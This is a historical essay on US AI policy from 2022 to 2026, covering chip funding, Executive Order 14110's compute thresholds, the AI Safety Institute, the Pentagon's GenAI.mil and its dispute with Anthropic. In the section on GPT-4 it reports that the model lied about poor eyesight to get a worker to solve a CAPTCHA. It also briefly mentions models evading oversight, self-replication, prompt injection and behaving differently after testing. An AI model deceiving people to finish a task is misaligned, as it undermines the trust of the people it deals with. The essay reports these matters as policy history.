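Officials still spoke about talent, and Sullivan made it the second of his four pillars in September 2022, ahead of protecting American technology. But most of the money went to chips, and support for chip manufacturing fared best of the Commission's large proposals. In the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, Congress provided $52 billion for semiconductors, more than the $35 billion that Schmidt and Work had thought necessary to revive manufacturing. The act also created a tax credit for chip factories, as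 the Commission had wanted. SCSP credits $400 billion of private investment with improving the domestic supply of chips.

The same act authorised a big increase in research spending and a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, a smaller version of the National Technology Foundation the Commission had proposed. Sullivan reminded his audience that Congress still had to appropriate the money. Congress gave the directorate well under $1 billion for fiscal 2024, while the commissioners had hoped for $20 billion a year by 2026.

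Congress has not established the Digital Service Academy. Members of both parties introduced a bill to create the civilian reserve corps in 2021, but it did not pass during that Congress. The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned just four technology executives as part-time officers.

Immigration reform came closest to passing in February 2022, when the House voted to exempt foreign scientists with doctorates from the limits on green cards, but negotiators dropped the measure before the CHIPS Act became law. Such reforms could be easy to draft. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed doubling the number of employment-based green cards by changing "140,000" to "280,000" in one clause of the immigration law. But a visa bill gets caught up in the argument about the southern border, while a chip factory brings jobs to a particular district.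 In 2024 the National Academies' *United States Needs New Strategy to Recruit and Retain STEM Talent* still recommended that Congress provide more green cards and pass a law modelled on the 1958 education act.

The Biden administration did what it could without Congress, such as letting some highly qualified scientists and engineers apply for permanent residence without an employer's sponsorship. Trump moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. The H-1B is the main temporary visa for skilled workers. A leading AI company can easily pay that much for a researcher it values in the millions, but a university or start-up often can't. The commissioners had wanted to make immigration easier for start-ups in particular.

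The commissioners had noted that 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese scientists who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there. A government that discourages such people needs to train or attract others. In a Quincy Institute brief, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) found little evidence of additional investment on the necessary scale and warned of "capacity erosion rather than strategic gain".

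Federal hiring has been erratic. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 started a drive to recruit AI specialists. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who built software for other agencies, and many other technologists left during that year's staff cuts. In December the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year terms. The academy's graduates would have owed five years of service, and the Commission had designed its Digital Corps so that technologists could spend a whole career in government.

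## ChatGPT and the legal category of dual-use foundation models, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release explains a good deal of what Washington did in the following year, though not the chip controls of October 2022, which preceded it. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, remarked that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that put the most powerful AI models in a legal category of their own.

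Parts of Biden's order, such as the passages on discrimination, built on White House work from before ChatGPT. Its attention to a few general-purpose models and the companies that made them was new.

### From ChatGPT to the executive order

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. The company kept the model's size and training compute secret. Altman later told senators that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for more than six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

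During that time a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers without help, and found that it could not. But in one exercise the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the exercise and carried out some steps for the model, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have deceived anyone on its own. Still, the exercise gave officials a concrete example of a machine misleading a person to get a task done.

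On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. In *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, McCabe called the meeting the administration's most visible response so far to demands for regulation. According to the White House (2023), the three main topics were how open the companies should be with policymakers and the public, how to check that AI systems are safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The national security adviser and the commerce secretary attended, but nobody from the Pentagon did.

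Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee twelve days later. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Blumenthal said perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs, while Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman testified that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies that could train the largest models (GeekWire, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*). The law firm Pillsbury noted that he also discussed how an agency might license AI programs, and that senators of both parties supported creating a federal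 AI agency. Licensing would have burdened OpenAI, though less than a start-up trying to catch up with it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement included no argument or probability, so it is poor evidence of how large the risk was. It probably had more effect on politics, because officials who might have sounded eccentric for raising loss of control in 2021 could now point out that the heads of the leading companies were worried too.

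On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). They promised to have staff and outsiders try to provoke harmful behavior in new models, to guard unreleased model weights, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the dangers testers would look for, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, and a model's ability to copy itself.

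The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and any others already released. The companies therefore took on few new duties for the products they were already selling. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step but argued that binding rules had to follow. Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

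Congress kept holding hearings, and on 25 July Amodei warned Blumenthal's subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system in September, but Congress did not enact it.

Biden told his staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace" on AI, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*. He believed that Washington had acted too late on social media. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, recalled that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had been alarmed by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Civil-rights groups and unions, meanwhile, pressed the White House to address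 harms that AI was already causing.

These accounts explain the hurry better than they explain the technical content. Biden's worry about voice cloning led him to make labelling AI-generated material a priority, but it does not explain the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The technical content came from specialists in the White House and at RAND, and its list of dangers closely resembles the one in the July commitments.

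### The definition, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a dual-use foundation model by five conditions:

- *"Trained on broad data."* This left out software that learns one job from one kind of example, such as finding vehicles in drone video.
- *"Generally uses self-supervision."* Self-supervised training is the kind that needs no human labels, such as learning to predict the next word. "Generally" allowed for later stages of training in which people grade the model's answers.
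- *"At least tens of billions of parameters."* Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. The drafters gave no exact minimum, so a company with a model of 15 billion parameters could have argued either way.
- *"Applicable across a wide range of contexts."* A chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and translates would qualify. A program that only plays chess would not.
- *Dangerous ability.* The model had to perform very well at tasks that posed "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did.

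The definition gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The Commission had called for research on alignment in 2021 without proposing any rule about it. Two and a half years later, a presidential order's definition of dual-use foundation models listed evading human oversight through deception alongside nuclear weapons. The wording leaves unclear whether the evader is a criminal using a model to hide from the police or the model itself. The order's reporting rules suggest that the drafters were thinking at least partly of the model itself, because companies had to report any tests of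 whether a model could replicate or spread itself.

Safeguards did not affect whether a model met the definition. A company might train its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas, but anyone who obtained the weights could retrain the model to answer them.

### What companies had to report

Nobody can be sure that a model is dangerous until it has been built and tested. The White House wanted information sooner, so it applied the reporting duty to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

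The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring these companies to report their training plans and how they protected training from interference. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, and it gave officials no new power to stop them.

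The commerce secretary was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to count. Until then, three temporary thresholds applied:

- 10²⁶ operations of training compute for any model;
- 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins;
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre, if its machines had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

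The general threshold was so high that probably no finished general-purpose model triggered the duty when Biden signed the order. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, counting six per parameter for each training token, or roughly one three-hundredth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

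The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, so a biological model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would have used about three times the threshold amount. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ operations. Such models fit the definition badly, since a model trained almost entirely on protein sequences has hardly trained on "broad data". The drafters got around this by applying the temporary thresholds to "any model" trained with enough compute.

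A cluster exactly at the third threshold, running at full speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

which is under 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the same job would take 29 days. The threshold corresponded to around 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023. Elon Musk's company xAI assembled a cluster of about that size in Memphis in 2024.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to require the reports. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office. The companies' reports were not public, so it is hard to judge what officials learned from them.

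### Objections and replies

Many researchers objected that compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 paper that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, shows the problem. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers had also begun building models that improve their answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question, and training compute does not include that computation.

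Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied in another 2024 paper that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute is useful for this because a company can calculate it before training starts. Test scores are more informative, but they are available only after the model exists and someone could steal it. The order's drafters seem to have agreed, since they told the commerce secretary to update the thresholds regularly.

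The threshold would have needed regular updates. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. An unchanged threshold would still cover the largest new models but miss many that were as capable as those it was written for. Lowering it would bring in more companies each year, including some that could barely afford the cost of reporting.

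Critics, many of them Republicans, objected to the use of emergency powers. They argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure supplies such as steel and ammunition, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software. His defenders could answer that the act lets the government collect information from industry, and that the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. The legal case for collecting information was therefore much stronger than a case for banning models would have been.

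In the order, Biden also used a second emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to have the Commerce Department propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* records that he therefore had to notify Congress of further steps in a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Congress had not voted for either arrangement, so the next president could remove both on the first day in office.

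Open models raised a different problem, because a company cannot report who holds weights that anyone can download. Developers of open models feared that the definition would lead to restrictions on publishing. Some safety researchers worried instead that the government could do very little with a report once the weights were public. Biden postponed the question by ordering a public consultation. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but monitoring is useful only if officials can act before a dangerous model is released.

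### The AI Safety Institute and the October 2024 memorandum

Biden ordered NIST to write guidance on testing, but his order did not mention an AI Safety Institute. Harris announced the institute two days later, during Britain's AI safety summit. The institute reached its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of the year it and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company. Congress allowed it at most $10 million for fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of what a single training run at the reporting threshold would have cost.

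On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which his order had called for to address military and intelligence uses of AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* described it as by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind. The memorandum kept the order's definitions but added the term *frontier AI model* for a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar tests.

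The new definition does not go out of date, because the cutting edge advances as models improve. It is also much vaguer. A company can calculate whether it will pass 10²⁶ operations, but it cannot know in advance where its model will rank, and officials could disagree about what counts as "near". The vagueness did little harm here because the testing was voluntary.

Biden made the institute the companies' main contact for these tests. If companies cooperated, it was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release. Its testers would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They would also check whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyberattack risks, and the Energy Department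 would run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

Much of the memorandum was in line with what the Commission had wanted. It made recruiting foreign AI experts a national security priority and required agencies to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to win their business. But the commissioners had mostly pictured a separate AI tool for each task, whereas Biden told agencies that many functions might be better served by a shared, general-purpose system. He also named model weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that foreign spies would want. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* interpreted the memorandum as reflecting a wish to preserve the American lead in frontier models and a fear of strategic surprise, but noted that the White House had not specified the military applications that such models would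 make possible.

The timing was bad. Even the tasks due within 90 days had a deadline of 22 January 2025, two days after the inauguration.

### Revocation, CAISI and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as item (ggg) on a long list of cancellations, according to Counsel Stack. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, and the Bureau's proposed rule went no further. Three days later Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan, according to the Federal Register (2025). He did not cancel the October memorandum by name. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA policy database, lists it as enacted, but the listing does not show how closely agencies still followed it.

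The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, saw the institute's core mission continuing, but Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

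The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) shows both continuity and change. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the unclassified tests and its place inside NIST. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omitted system autonomy, which Biden had included alongside these three. The words "such as" left the centre free to test for it anyway, but an office with little money tends to start with what its secretary has named. The centre was also to assess foreign models for hidden weaknesses and political influence. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given.

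The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is fair, because the order itself had mainly required reports. Trump's advisers largely agreed with Biden's about the risks. They warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They reasoned that American models would give an early view of what adversaries would have later. The plan called for CAISI to test frontier systems with their developers and to recruit leading researchers.

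Trump's advisers also admitted that the inner workings of frontier models were "poorly understood". They recommended a programme at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on *interpretability* (working out why a model produces its outputs), control, and resistance to attack. They justified it as the Commission had, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot make full use of systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, and did not mention models that deceive their overseers. Much as the Commission had, they named slow adoption as the main bottleneck. They settled the argument over open weights by encouraging companies to publish them.

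In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the passages on frontier risks and interpretability but noted that their value would depend on what agencies did with them. The plan made recommendations and did not legally bind companies. At the federal level, the testing office and most of the list of dangers outlasted Biden's order, but the legal category and the duty to report did not.

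California put both of the lost elements into state law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Biden's order. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The plans must cover catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user.

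## The Pentagon's adoption of large language models, 2023–2026

In August 2023, between the AI companies' voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order, the Pentagon set up a task force to find out what its staff could do with language models. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023). While White House officials were asking what a powerful model might let a criminal or an enemy do, Hicks mentioned risks but mainly wanted to know where the models would be useful and how to use them responsibly.

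### Task Force Lima

The new group, Task Force Lima, belonged to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which was responsible for adoption. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo led it. Hicks gave it five aims: to speed up promising projects, connect people who were working separately, evaluate possible uses, educate staff, and coordinate with allies, industry and universities. It could recommend policy but not issue it. Lugo had 18 months, a core team of about 15 and some 500 contacts elsewhere in the department, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*.

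The task force began by asking people in the department what they wanted. It had more than 180 proposed uses by late 2023 and close to 230 by March 2024, MeriTalk reported. The proposals included debugging software, assessing bomb damage, summarising documents and answering questions about personnel rules. Lugo estimated that about 60 percent of them were only requests for a chatbot.

Some units were already using such tools in their daily work, but Lugo focused on low-risk tasks. Hicks told reporters that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

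### One use case: summarising email

In Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024), Lugo explained the difficulty with the example of a tool that summarises a person's email so that they need not read every message. It works well until it leaves out the one message telling them to be at a meeting with their boss.

The task force set a minimum standard for each kind of task and then looked for a model that met it. Lugo compared this to self-driving cars, which need more ability on some roads than on others. A tester could apply the method to email by marking the important messages in a set of inboxes and counting how many the summaries left out. If a tool caught 99 percent of them, an officer who receives five important messages a day would still miss one about every 20 working days, which might be acceptable for newsletters but not for orders.

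Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications. Hicks hoped that models designed to cite their sources would make fewer factual errors, and a citation lets the reader check a sentence that looks wrong. But a message the model leaves out has no citation, so the officer can be sure of finding it only by reading the whole inbox, which takes the time the tool was supposed to save.

Lugo was describing a general weakness of the technology, and the task force's public summary gives no test scores. In March 2024 the Pentagon held a blind test of an AI logistics tool, in which staff from several military commands had to quickly recommend how to move supplies. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the exercise, said language models could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours", but he did not say how good the plans were.

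### What the task force found

In December 2024 the Pentagon released CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). The task force found many possible uses for the models, but warned that they made things up, could not explain their answers, had security weaknesses and were hard to test. It advised leaders to use the models only for suitable tasks.

The task force also worried about leaks of secret information. An employee who pastes a document into a public chatbot sends it to a company's computers, which is why the Space Force temporarily banned such tools in 2023. The task force recommended giving staff a safer alternative by expanding experimental chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, which ran on the military's own networks. Even those do not solve the problem of "classification by aggregation", in which facts that are harmless on their own reveal a secret when combined. A model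 that can summarise thousands of documents makes this much easier to do by accident.

Its other complaints were about procurement, technical talent and computing power. The Pentagon's purchasing rules were written for hardware, but a language model may need replacing within months. Even the most advanced pilot projects lacked enough computing power. The commissioners had made similar complaints about procurement and talent, but in 2021 they considered computing power widely available.

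### From pilot projects to GenAI.mil

On 11 December 2024 Radha Plumb, the head of CDAO, closed Task Force Lima, as the task force had recommended, and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The cell had an initial $100 million, according to AFCEA. CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. Its pilot areas came from the task force's work and included military uses such as command and control, planning, logistics, intelligence and cyber operations, and administrative uses such as finance, personnel, health records and procurement. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the cell's deputy director called it the "natural evolution" of Task Force Lima.

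The Pentagon then contracted directly with the companies that made the leading models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that CDAO gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling in July. Together the four contracts could cost up to $800 million, eight times the cell's starting budget. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time.

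In December 2025, the last month of the Commission's "AI-ready by 2025" target, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Users can chat with a model, upload files and have it search those files for answers. They have used it for work ranging from job descriptions to reports for Congress, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

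Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million on GenAI.mil by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). The latest figure, from a senior official, is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

These figures show that many people have tried the tools, but give little indication of how much they rely on them. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per person since the launch. Although many of those people had joined recently, the average is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's description of 1.5 million *daily* users a few weeks later. Fortune (2026)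 noted in June that nobody had yet shown whether the work done with the tools was good.

In an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of putting new models into use within 30 days of their public release. He also told staff to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, but staff got it only on 31 August, almost seven months later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. The commissioners had complained about similar approval delays.

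### Did language models change the adoption agenda?

At first the Pentagon mostly fitted language models into its existing agenda. Task Force Lima looked for tasks where the models could be useful, ran pilots and asked for better procurement, much as the Commission would have advised for any other kind of AI.

A general-purpose chatbot needs much less preparation than the single-purpose tools the commissioners had in mind, because staff can paste text into it and copy the answer out. This is probably why GenAI.mil grew so quickly. It also means the Pentagon can report millions of users without having changed how it plans and fights, or having done much of the integration that the Commission considered difficult.

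The task force's concerns differed from those of frontier-risk researchers. It wanted to know how often a model would make mistakes, while a frontier-risk researcher would also ask whether a model might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. The task force feared that employees would give secrets to a model, while the White House also feared that spies would steal the model itself. The two agendas can conflict over procurement, because the task force wanted the Pentagon to get new models sooner, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability may need to hold a model back.

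This division made sense because Biden's October 2024 memorandum had assigned other agencies to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Task Force Lima did not need to repeat those tests. It cited the memorandum twice, both times for its call to use advanced AI with safeguards.

The division makes less sense for agents. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by April 2026. Many may do simple jobs. But an agent that can send messages and change files could misread an email and take a wrong action before anyone notices, so the Pentagon has to work out how to detect and stop an agent that is doing something nobody wanted. Congress raised the longer-term question when it ordered the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. In September 2026 the department's top AI officer dismissed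 calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also required every Pentagon AI contract to allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic would not agree. The best public account of what followed is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

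American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

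On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

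The Pentagon argued that the elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and he warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. Thayer (2026) made a more moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses.

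Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough protection, because AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company's limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or shut down a model it had delivered.

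The Pentagon had a strong case for wanting a supplier that accepted its terms, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose one. Its claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model was much weaker. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential only days before he called it a danger, and on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. A supplier can still cause trouble without sabotage, however. Claude has to be replaced with a newly trained model rather than updated, so a military that relied on it would need Anthropic's cooperation to keep up with its rivals.

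The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that Hegseth had misused the older of the two laws, which Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges had stressed at a hearing in May how unpredictable such models are. That unpredictability is as much a reason for caution about Gemini, ChatGPT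 and Grok as about Claude.

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) thought in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

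Anthropic also had support from people who disagree on many other issues. Saif Khan, who had worked on chip controls under Biden, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy under Trump, joined the same legal brief supporting the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in a separate brief, although their employers stood to gain business at Anthropic's expense.

Google had already turned down military work in 2018, when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, after its employees protested. Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military and have a say in how it used the product. The Commission had worried that agencies knew too little to judge their contractors. It had not planned for a contractor that understood its product well enough to tell the Pentagon what not to use it for, and was willing to lose the contract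 over those limits.

The power this gives a supplier depends on the Pentagon's alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and by the end of August it had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. But in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

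## The Special Competitive Studies Project after the Commission, 2021–2026

When the Commission closed in October 2021, its leaders stayed together. On 5 October Eric Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), with the Commission's vice chair, Robert Work, on the board and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, as chief executive. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue* that the Commission's team would carry on with Schmidt's backing. In January 2025 SCSP urged the incoming Trump administration to start several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Two months later Schmidt co-wrote a paper warning that such a project could provoke sabotage or war.

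### Schmidt's money and Kissinger's model

SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes the new body as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. SCSP's board had members from both parties, including Michèle Flournoy, who had run Pentagon policy under Obama; Nadia Schadlow, who had been a deputy national security adviser under Trump; and Mac Thornberry, the Republican congressman who had picked Schmidt for the Commission.

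SCSP's format was Henry Kissinger's idea, according to its promotional magazine, *AI Today* (2025). In the 1950s Kissinger had directed the Special Studies Project, for which Nelson Rockefeller brought together people from business, universities and government to study the country's problems in the Cold War. In January 1958, soon after Sputnik, one of the project's panels urged Washington to spend about $3 billion more on defence each year. In a letter in SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Kissinger recalled that the project was meant to explain matters that the government might find hard to tell the public.

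SCSP kept the Commission's main premise, that competition with China over technology was the central fact of world politics. It also took on some of the Commission's staff, including PJ Maykish and Rama Elluru, and some of its unfinished proposals. In 2022, for example, it recommended the Commission's proposed reserve corps and digital academy as sources of recruits for the intelligence agencies. But Schmidt and Bajraktari thought "getting AI right was only the beginning", and added biotechnology, energy, networks and manufacturing to the list of technologies America had to lead.

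As a private body, SCSP had no closing date and no list of topics from Congress. By September 2023 it credited more than 60 staff and research assistants, about three times as many people as the Commission had started with. It could also address a wider audience, and in 2025 it held a three-day AI exhibition in Washington, ran workshops at universities and launched an online course that it hoped about 25,000 federal workers would take.

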